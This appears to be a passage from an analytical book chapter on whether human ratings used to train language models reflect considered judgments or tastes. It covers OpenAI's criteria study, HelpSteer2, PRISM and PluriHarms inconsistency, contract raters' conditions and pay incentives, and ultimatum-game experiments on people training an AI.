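OpenAI first used the data to compare people's rankings, based on their own preferences, with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It had a reasoning model rank the same responses by the Model Spec, and people agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the study might not capture broader social considerations, such as the danger of large-scale targeted political persuasion, and that more consequential changes would need further deliberation and expert input.

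Asking raters what would be best for the world invites them to think about other people, but it gives them no information about how a permissive rule might help someone run a propaganda campaign. This reasonably limits what the rankings can show. Whether a sample of the public has the authority to settle such questions is a separate issue.

Hitzig and colleagues focused on the criteria instead. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each rater saw six possible criteria and scored them from −10, for something the model should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. Raters could also write and score their own. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained, or roughly 15 per prompt.

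The raters' criteria mix moral and non-moral standards. In responses to a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued, raters favored a clear moral objection to discrimination, a tone that neither scolds nor applauds him, and a mention of the business advantages of women in leadership. In responses to a question about universal basic income, they wanted evidence from pilot schemes.

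The researchers used these criteria to score responses. In the full version, each criterion that a response meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

contribution = average rating × n^(1/4).

A criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average contributes 6 × 2, or 12, while one that a single person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10. The researchers add up the contributions and divide by the highest achievable total. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria and scores a response by the share of them it meets.

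Removing conflicts can change the moral content. The short list for the hiring prompt keeps the legal warning and the business case, and includes an instruction to challenge sexist stereotypes. It leaves out the explicit moral objection and the call for a neutral tone. A developer who used only this list wouldn't know that raters had supported an outright condemnation.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants. The raters ranked three responses to each prompt in a subset of 140: the crowd's earlier favorite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a single order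 for each prompt, scores from the full criteria matched the crowd's order for 75 percent of pairs, and scores from the short list matched it for 76 percent.

The gap between the two results needn't mean that the criteria describe individuals badly. Suppose that for every pair, 72 percent of raters share the majority's choice, and the score picks the majority's choice 75 percent of the time. It will then match a rater chosen at random

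0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.61

of the time. No score that gives everyone the same answer can match all the members of a divided crowd. On the original responses, the criteria matched the crowd's order less well, for 61 percent of pairs with the full version and 58 percent with the short one. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly, because the sets of responses were different.

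These results are some evidence that people's choices follow standards they can put into words. Criteria from one group helped predict how new people, who had never seen the criteria, would rank new responses, which should not have worked if raters had mostly been choosing on a whim. But shared tastes would also be predictable. People who like concrete examples may ask for them, and others with the same taste will rank responses with examples higher. The criteria show what raters wanted from a response, but not whether they thought anyone would be mistaken to want something else.

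### Reasons for choosing between everyday answers

OpenAI selected prompts where values matter, so its raters had more opportunity than most to give moral reasons. Nvidia collected similar written reasons from raters judging responses to ordinary requests. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses, say how much better one was, and explain their choice.

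The guidelines rank following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. In one example, a user asks for a list whose items start with lower-case letters. One response is rated much worse because it uses capital letters and gets the facts about respiration wrong, and neither reason is a moral one.

The guidelines also let annotators call a response "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference, provided that both responses followed the instructions and were equally correct. About a third of the pairs received this overall rating, though not always because of taste, since the category also covered small differences in clarity and formatting. In the training method that worked best for Wang and colleagues, a "much better" rating counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one, so the comparisons most open to taste had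 the least influence.

The researchers used a language model to classify the reasons. Of these, 77.5 percent discussed helpfulness, 61.4 percent correctness, 30.3 percent coherence and 23.6 percent length. Only 5.9 percent mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humor. Annotators had just scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length, so they could be expected to use the same terms to explain their choices. The researchers didn't ask the language model to look for harm, fairness or any other moral consideration, so the figures can't show that moral reasons were absent, although the guidelines gave annotators little cause to offer any.

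Nvidia also treated disagreement differently from OpenAI. The annotators' original ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, and later dropped pairs with no overall winner. Kappa rose to 0.878, partly because they had selected for agreement. If annotators disagree about whether a list begins with a capital letter, at least one of them is wrong, and discarding the outlier probably improves the data. But the same procedure could have discarded the ranking of the one rater on the beef prompt who put B last for overlooking beef's wider effects on society.

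## PRISM and PluriHarms: raters who contradict themselves

Nvidia's annotators disagreed with one another, but a rater can also contradict herself by scoring a response highly on one occasion and badly on the next. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two published datasets, and they argue that many of the answers developers train on may not express a preference. That would be equally a problem for the verdict reading and for the view that raters report their tastes, because a person with no opinion of a response has neither judged it nor liked it.

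### Answers with no opinion behind them

The idea comes from research on political surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions years apart, a person's first answer on some issues did little to predict the later ones. He concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues and had answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence that survey results can change dramatically when respondents can answer "I don't know". Critics replied that people who do have opinions can also give unstable answers when a question is vague.

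In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued for a less extreme possibility, that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate, although the risk is the same.

A developer can still learn from a constructed preference, but not from a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defend training on it.

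### Gaps of 15 points

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening message, saw up to four responses, and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good.

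*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests that someone might send to a chatbot, shown without responses. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. Raters were to use their own values and judgment for scores in between.

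Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

Some gaps were very large. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello", a polite greeting with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored two requests for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor. The rater gave 100 to the one that asked how to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to the one that asked how to raise the power by changing boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

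### Gaps that aren't contradictions

Many of the other gaps are easier to defend. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, the participant scored two different answers, and someone who gives "Jacob Zuma" a score of 20 and the correct president a score of 90 hasn't contradicted herself.

This probably explains why two figures for PRISM differ so much. The pooled rate of inconsistency is 19.9 percent, but the median rate per rater in the appendix is 56.4 percent. A pooled rate and a median can differ because some people contribute more pairs than others, but the main reason seems to be that the figures come from different sets of pairs. The appendix also includes an analysis of a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9 percent have a gap of at least 15 points, and the median apparently comes from that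 set. For PluriHarms, the appendix uses the original 673 pairs, and the median of 36.7 percent is close to the pooled rate.

The larger set includes 26,582 pairs with identical prompts, so most of it must consist of different responses to the same prompt. Participants wrote their own prompts and held only about five conversations each, so they can hardly have scored the same exchange twice that often. But scoring four responses to one message produces six pairs with the same prompt. The 56.4 percent therefore seems mostly to reflect how often people thought one answer was much better than another, which is what the PRISM researchers had asked them to decide.

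The PluriHarms count has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic story about children abusing a cat. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction they expected. Some pairs may have been written to differ, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two.

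Excluding the gaps in the expected direction and the smaller ones leaves 78 observations, or 11.6 percent of the total. In 31 of these, the rater scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. In the other 47, the rater scored equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart. Those 47 are 16.7 percent of the observations on the three equivalent pairs.

| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
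|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Raters were consistent when the request was obviously harmless. On the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at the averages would have missed the inconsistency. On the reactor prompts, the second wording lowered the average by about 15 points. A rater who knows little about reactors might mistake a question about maximizing power for one about efficiency. She would then be applying the concept of harm but getting the facts wrong.

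A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and some of these decisions are debatable. In one prompt about objects people use to injure themselves, the user adds that they want to avoid the risks. The researcher expected raters to find it less harmful than a version without that remark, but 11.2 percent scored it more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, though some raters may have suspected that the remark was an excuse. The rater who gave the milder cat story 100 and the more graphic one 6 is harder to defend, unless she confused the two ends of the scale.

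Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains these results, because the raters had passed attention checks and could tell clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones. This makes it unlikely that the raters ignored the whole task, but it doesn't rule out a lapse on one prompt in 150.

### Greetings, facts and values

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They classed 25 of these (57 percent) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

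The 57 percent comes from 44 cases selected because their scores were at least 15 points apart, so it doesn't mean that most PRISM scores are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this selection prevents them from estimating how common non-attitudes are in general.

The figure is also weak evidence about moral questions, because all 25 non-attitudes concerned either routine exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, or factual answers. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so some link between content and category was bound to appear. They nevertheless see that link as a sign that their categories are meaningful.

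Their test also works badly for factual answers. One participant scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container that people hide for others to find, at 89 and then at 15. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude because nothing in the answer could explain the swing. But a rater can judge whether an answer is accurate without having a preference. This participant may have believed the explanation the first time and doubted it the second, in which case she made two judgments and one was wrong.

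Even the greeting can be interpreted another way. "Perfect" has no stated standard, so the participant may have given 100 because nothing was wrong with the reply, 50 because it was ordinary, and 10 because it was uninformative. She may also have scored it relative to the other replies on the screen. Both explanations are guesses, but under either one she had an opinion each time she gave a score.

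In the cases of confusion, the model had just repeated the user's message. One participant gave such a reply scores of both 47 and 1, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that the score of 1 correctly identifies the failure. A score can be correct in this way only if it records a judgment about the reply.

### Strict raters and consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They infer that inconsistency makes the pooled data more permissive. But "consistent" has a different meaning in this analysis, which doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated for each rater and theme

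inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance for the same number of her scores chosen at random.

Variance measures how widely scores are spread. A ratio well below 1 means that her scores within a theme are closer together than her scores overall, which the researchers take as a sign of stable preferences. They take a ratio near 1 to suggest weak or absent preferences.

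Suppose each theme contains five prompts, from mild to extreme. One rater scores them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 in every theme. Her scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall, so her ratio is about 1. Another rater gives every prompt about children 95 and every prompt about privacy 45, however extreme it is. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. By this measure the second rater is perfectly consistent and the first seems to have hardly any preferences, although the first has paid more attention to what each prompt asks for. Li and colleagues chose prompts across a range of severity, so some raters may have high ratios because they noticed the differences.

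Even with a better measure, the stricter raters might be wrong. A rater who gave 100 to every prompt that mentioned a reactor, including a schoolchild's question about how one works, would never contradict herself. To find out whether the strict raters were more accurate, researchers would need an independent standard, such as a nuclear engineer's opinion.

The claim that removing inconsistent raters reversed 18.6 percent of majority harm labels needs similar caution. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If all 150 prompts were in the simulation, removing the inconsistent raters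 changed 11.3 percent of labels. Adding the other 11 prompts gives 18.7 percent, close to the published figure, but those labels changed when the consistent raters were removed. Removing half the raters at random would also change some labels, so the consistent half should be compared with a random half.

### Unstable verdicts

Suppose a magistrate gives a burglar six months in prison, and a week later gives another two years for an almost identical crime. His sentences are inconsistent but still judgments, so we can criticize him for the inconsistency. There would be nothing to criticize if he wanted soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday. Similarly, a rater contradicts herself only if her scores are claims about the response. If they record what she enjoyed at the time, her mood may have changed.

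Instability is therefore compatible with the verdict reading, though it makes each verdict worth less. Constructing an answer on the spot is also compatible with it. A magistrate has no opinion about a case before he hears it, and a rater can't have a settled opinion of a response she has never seen. The verdict reading depends on whether the considerations that move her are relevant to the question.

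One PRISM participant scored a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced one time and evasive another. Both are reasonable grounds for a score, and she may have weighed them differently each time. It is harder to defend a rater who finds one reactor prompt more harmful than another just because "override" sounds alarming, since how the word sounds is irrelevant by her own standard, if she has one.

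A true non-attitude is a more serious problem for the verdict reading, because a rater who clicks without forming any view isn't applying the concept in the question. She doesn't fit the argument's premise that raters answer sincerely and competently. But that premise is about most raters, and neither dataset shows that most answers are non-attitudes.

It is also unclear how often unstable scores mean unstable comparisons. If a participant scores two responses 60 and 40 one day and 90 and 70 the next, both scores have risen by 30 points, but she still prefers the same response. There is less direct evidence on repeated choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who judged the same pairs twice made the same choice 68 percent of the time.

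### What asking again could reveal

That 68 percent fits two very different accounts. On the first, which resembles Converse's, people have a firm view in a share s of comparisons and in effect toss a coin in the rest. Then

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.68,

so s is 0.36, and nearly two thirds of the answers have no view behind them. On the second account, people lean towards one response in every comparison, and choose it with probability p each time. The formula for agreement between two raters then applies to one rater asked twice:

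p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68,

so p is 0.8, and every answer has some view behind it.

Asking a third time wouldn't help. If the researchers record only whether answers match, both accounts predict that all three will be the same in 52 percent of comparisons. Asking a fourth time would separate them:

| Pattern over four occasions | Firm views and coin tosses | A leaning in every comparison |
|---|---|---|
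| All four the same | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| Three against one | 32.0% | 43.5% |
| Two against two | 24.0% | 15.4% |

Coin tosses produce more even splits. The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones, so raters mustn't remember what they chose. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items before a repeat, and for thorough studies they suggest waiting one or two weeks. They estimate that repeating 5 percent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

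But repeated ratings, however many, can't be used to distinguish a fallible judge from a person with changeable tastes, and neither can agreement between raters. Repetition also can't be used to detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

Rewording an item can help where the standard is clear. A person may reasonably enjoy one phrasing more than another, but two requests for the same dangerous instructions should get the same harm score. The researcher has to keep the meaning of the question the same. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking whether a response is "accurate" and whether it is "accurate and complete" are different questions, so a rater who answers them differently hasn't contradicted herself.

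An "unsure" option would let raters with no view say so. Some raters would probably use it to avoid a difficult decision, and others would still guess, especially if they were short of time.

A researcher could also show a rater two conflicting answers she had given and ask her to explain them. As in the test for different meanings of "helpful", a rater who had been judging should be willing to correct an answer, unless she could point to a difference between the items that justified both. A rater who had been reporting a taste could stand by both answers. A rater who had no view either time might be unable to explain her answers, but she might also make up a reason on the spot. The researcher could check for this by testing whether her stated reason predicted her choices on new pairs.

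## Contractors rating Google's models: time limits, pay and agreement checks

PRISM let participants decide what made a response good. People who rate responses for a living usually have guidelines, a time limit for each task and an employer who reviews their work. Journalists have described these conditions in some detail for the contractors who rate Google's models, although Google disputes part of what the workers said.

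### What reporters found

Alba (2023) based the Bloomberg report *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* on internal documents and interviews with contractors from outside companies such as Appen and Accenture. Several contractors withheld their names for fear of losing their jobs. The documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The workers said that pay could be as low as $14 an hour and that training was minimal.

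According to the documents, raters had to judge a response's helpfulness partly by how specific, current and coherent it was. They also had to make sure it wasn't harmful, offensive or misleading. One worker had recently compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care, rating them for helpfulness and relevance. So raters were answering evaluative questions, as the first premise of the argument for the verdict reading requires.

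The guidelines let raters rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and didn't require a "rigorous fact check" to assess helpfulness. In one example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines treated this as a minor error, so a rater who let it pass was applying the standard correctly. But another example concerned the dosage of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, where a wrong number could hurt someone.

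Workers told Alba that they assessed answers about medication and state law without expertise in either. Documents from December 2024 suggest that this became official policy for some raters. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could previously skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate. The new guidance was to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know.

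Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. If so, a rater who knows no law could competently give a legal answer a high mark for its layout, and it would be a mistake to later read that mark as a judgment of the legal advice.

By 2025, generalist raters at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). "Super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97 percent accurate but forbade them from asking each other too many questions, while OpenAI's raters could raise edge cases in a shared chat room. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

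The Alphabet Workers Union also filed a federal complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had banned discussion of wages in its online social spaces and fired a worker who raised the subject (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Google said that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions. AFP reports that GlobalLogic later fired almost 250 people after several had complained about pay discrepancies.

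Poor pay matters here if it leads raters to work too fast or to give the answers that keep them employed. It doesn't by itself turn a moral judgment into a preference.

### Whether three minutes is enough

Three minutes may be more than enough for some tasks and far too short for others. A rater who reads about 240 words a minute would need about half a minute to read two responses of 57 words, the median length in PRISM. She would need more than three minutes to read two 400-word answers, even without looking anything up.

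Researchers elsewhere have measured how long raters take. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items in a harmlessness dataset and 100 in a helpfulness dataset, spending just under a minute on each judgment, excluding long pauses. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took an average of about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Google's shortest deadline would have given the first group ample time but would have been too short for much of the second group's work.

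A fast judgment can still be a moral one. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that most moral judgments come from intuition. A person suddenly thinks an act is wrong, without being aware of having reasoned about it, and looks for reasons afterwards. Haidt still called this a moral judgment, because he defined moral judgments as evaluations of people's actions or character by virtues that their culture treats as obligatory. This definition sets no minimum time, so a rater who rejects a degrading joke within five seconds may be making a moral judgment.

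Time pressure is a bigger problem when raters must judge something they can't see at a glance. A rater with no time to check the dose of lisinopril can still see which answer is longer, neater or more confident, and she may choose it for that reason.

### Length, lists and flattery

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for such influences in PRISM, using 29,347 responses that 1,396 participants had scored from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for other features of the text, the model that wrote each response and its position on the screen. A response one standard deviation longer than another scored 5.56 points higher on average. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and the language of refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.14.

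Participants also tended to describe longer responses as more factual and informative. These descriptions had almost no relation to the density of numbers and capitalized words, a rough measure of how many facts a response contains per hundred words. A participant who found a longer response more informative could still have been right, because the longer of two equally dense responses contains more facts.

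Some participants evidently knew that they cared about length. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback and found that 24 percent had asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, and 7 percent for shorter ones. Those who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. These participants had an opinion about length more than they used it as a shortcut, although that opinion may have been a matter of taste.

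To separate length from content, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority's choice.

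People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose responses that had more of the feature (average correlation −0.12). The exception was lists, which people favored about as often as reward models did.

For four of the five features, participants had three or four minutes per comparison, about as long as Google's shortest deadline, and earned $1 for each, or $15 an hour. They had to justify each choice in writing, and Bharadwaj and colleagues warned them that careless justifications would be rejected. Nobody made more than three comparisons per study. Contractors who rate responses all day have the same few minutes but lack these safeguards against fatigue and guessing.

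In ordinary training data, surface features and quality are harder to separate. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. Annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5 percent of the time when the other answer had none. They might have preferred the list itself, or the people and models that use lists might also write better answers.

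Earlier research gives more reason to worry about tone. Chen and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which people overestimated how factual assertive responses were and preferred responses that agreed with the user. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) addresses the related danger that people will act on what a confident model tells them. The preference for longer responses can also be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

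Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues varied how much time people had, so their results can't show how much hurry increases the influence of surface features such as length. A rater who picks the longer answer because she takes length as a sign of thoroughness is still making a judgment, though on weak evidence, while one who picks it only to get to the next task isn't judging anything. A reward model trained on either rater's choices could learn to favor length.

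### Paying for a match

Workers told Alba that their employers seemed to grade them by automated methods that nobody explained. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker who had written to Congress about the job, said an AI system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. GlobalLogic's 97 percent target applied to content moderators, and Fraizer doesn't explain how the company measured accuracy. So these reports don't show that anyone paid Google's raters only for matching a checker.

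Where an employer does reward matches with a checker's answer, a rater can earn more by choosing the response she thinks is worse. Suppose she thinks A is better but believes there is a 70 percent chance that the checker's answer is B. If she earns a dollar for a match and nothing otherwise, she can expect an average of 70 cents for choosing B and 30 cents for choosing A. If she chooses B for the money, the label records her prediction of the checker's answer, even though she thinks A is better.

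She might still choose A, out of honesty or to teach the system something, but it will cost her an average of 40 cents each time. An accuracy target can cost her more. Suppose she rates 100 pairs, agrees with the checker on 90, and faces this choice on the other ten. She should expect seven mismatches and a score of 93 percent if she gives her own opinion on those ten, or three mismatches and a score of 97 percent if she predicts the checker's.

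When a rater expects the checker to agree with her, giving her own opinion is also most likely to get her paid. The incentive therefore distorts only the labels where she expects to disagree, and a developer who hires several raters presumably wants to know about those disagreements. It can also make agreement rates meaningless. If 60 percent of a large group of raters think B is better and 40 percent think A is, two raters drawn at random will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If they all expect the checker to say B and answer accordingly, they will always agree, even though none of them has changed their mind.

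Matching a checker is different from applying an employer's standard, which OpenAI's raters could do without accepting it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes a game with an official scorer whose rulings are final. A player who calls out the score is applying the scoring rule rather than predicting what the scorer will say. A rater who asks which response the guidelines favor is like that player. If the checker applies the guidelines well, she will usually match him. If he tends to overlook false claims in well-written answers, a rater who wants to be paid has to learn to overlook them too.

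Screening raters for agreement, as OpenAI did with its 75 percent cutoff, creates a similar incentive, but mainly before the work starts. Researchers still use this method. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 15 people per language judged how certain 15 model outputs sounded. The researchers kept the six who best matched their own labels, then narrowed the group to three.

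An employer can also tie pay to a check that doesn't compare a rater's answers with anyone else's. Annotators for *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) decided whether an AI agent should answer directly or use a tool to get fresh information, given how much time had passed. They were free to disagree with one another, but the researchers thought that anyone who chose the tool after a short gap should also choose it after a much longer one. They paid nothing to annotators who broke this rule more than twice in a survey. However, a person who chose the tool every time without reading anything would also pass.

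Paying raters per comparison has a different drawback, because it gives them a reason to consider each comparison less carefully. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports paying people this way to encourage careful consideration, and setting a time limit to imitate users who judge quickly.

### Signs of a considered judgment

A developer who wants to know whether a label was a considered judgment could start by asking the rater for a reason. This needn't take long if the rater gives it while choosing. In the study of long answers, annotators took an average of 455 seconds when they marked the passages they liked or disliked, up from 419 without marking. Explaining a choice afterwards can take much longer. The evaluators for *PERSONAJUDGE* needed about five minutes per item to talk through their reasoning.

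A rater's reason has to match her choice. If she says she chose B because it gives the right dose, B should give the right dose, or at least one she had grounds to believe was right. Even a good reason may not be why she chose B. Haidt and his colleagues asked people about a brother and sister who slept together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Many said it was wrong because a child might have genetic defects. When an interviewer reminded them about the contraception, they gave up that reason but still called it wrong. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices reflected the qualities they perceived in a response more than its measurable features. A participant drawn to a longer answer could sincerely say she chose it because it was informative.

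To check the reason about the dose, the developer could use Bharadwaj and colleagues' method. It would add padding to A, whose dose is wrong, and then show the pair to other raters who gave the same kind of reason. If many of them chose A, they weren't judging on accuracy alone.

He could also test whether raters keep their choices when they have more time. Some raters would judge the same pairs again without a deadline, and others with the original one. The second group is necessary because people change some of their answers anyway, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. If raters with extra time changed 45 percent of their choices and raters with the old deadline changed 32 percent, the 13-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of hurry. A choice that a rater keeps could still be a taste, but it is better evidence of a verdict if the rater also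 defends it by a standard that the response meets.

Recording how long each choice took would be cheaper, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard datasets don't yet include response times. Response times also may not reveal much about an individual choice. In the data that *ResponseRank* (2025) examines, the typical correlation between an annotator's response times and strength of preference was only −0.08.

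None of these checks removes the incentive to match the checker. To remove it, the developer could pay a flat rate for a random share of the tasks, tell raters which tasks those are, and ask about each pair both which response is better and which one the checker will choose. The rater in the example could then answer A to the first question and B to the second without losing money.

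## Ultimatum game experiments: people who know they are training an AI

A rater may also give a response a rating that doesn't match her own opinion of it because she wants to change the AI system. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis looked for this motive in people who played a bargaining game and believed that an AI would learn from their choices.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum such as $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but in experiments people often reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total.

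*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares this game with a version in which a rejection costs only the responder money. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ordinary game and 6.5 percent in the other version. The proposers didn't know which version they were playing, and their offers didn't differ significantly between the two. A $2 offer is presumably just as unfair in both, so people who reject one in the ordinary game are trying to affect the proposer as well as judging the offer.

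### Giving up a few cents to make an AI fair

In the first of two experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analyzed the choices of 213 people recruited online. Each person played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with a partner described as an AI and 12 with a partner described as another participant. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed offers of $3 or less as unfair.

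The researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI and that they would meet this AI in a later session. In every round, these people saw a reminder: a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 people, the control group, heard nothing about training.

Participants had little real money at stake. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost at most 15 cents. If every amount was offered equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers gave up an average of 5 cents.

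People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than people who did not (p = 0.01), and about as many of the fair ones. Treiman and colleagues show the rates only in charts, but their test statistic implies a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations of individuals' acceptance rates. Whether the partner was an AI or a person made no significant difference.

These trainers might have rejected unfair offers to earn more money later. The researchers had promised a 15 percent bonus in the later session, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn them an extra 45 cents. The second experiment added a group of 107 people who trained an AI that only other participants would meet. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the 101 people in the control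 group, by roughly 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations. They also rejected more of the offers classed as fair, apparently because some turned down $4.

Self-interest doesn't easily explain why people gave up money to improve the offers that strangers would receive. Nor does a simple dislike of small offers, which should have been equally common in all three groups because the researchers assigned people at random. But Treiman and colleagues suggest that people may have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return. They also note that in other studies people accepted unfair offers more often when more money was at stake.

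The researchers didn't explain how the AI would learn, and a rejection teaches fairness only to some kinds of system. Suppose an AI proposer tries to make as much money as possible, and responders always accept $5 but accept $2 with probability p. Offering $5 earns the AI $5, and offering $2 earns it an average of $8p, so it does better with the low offer when

8p > 5, that is, when p > 0.625.

If people accept the $2 offer 70 percent of the time, the AI will keep making it. If trainers reject it often enough to lower that rate to 60 percent, the AI will switch to $5, but only because it has learned that $5 now earns it more. An AI designed to leave responders with as little as possible would instead learn from these rejections to favor low offers, because responders get nothing when they reject an offer.

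### Five experiments and a return visit

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their choices to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

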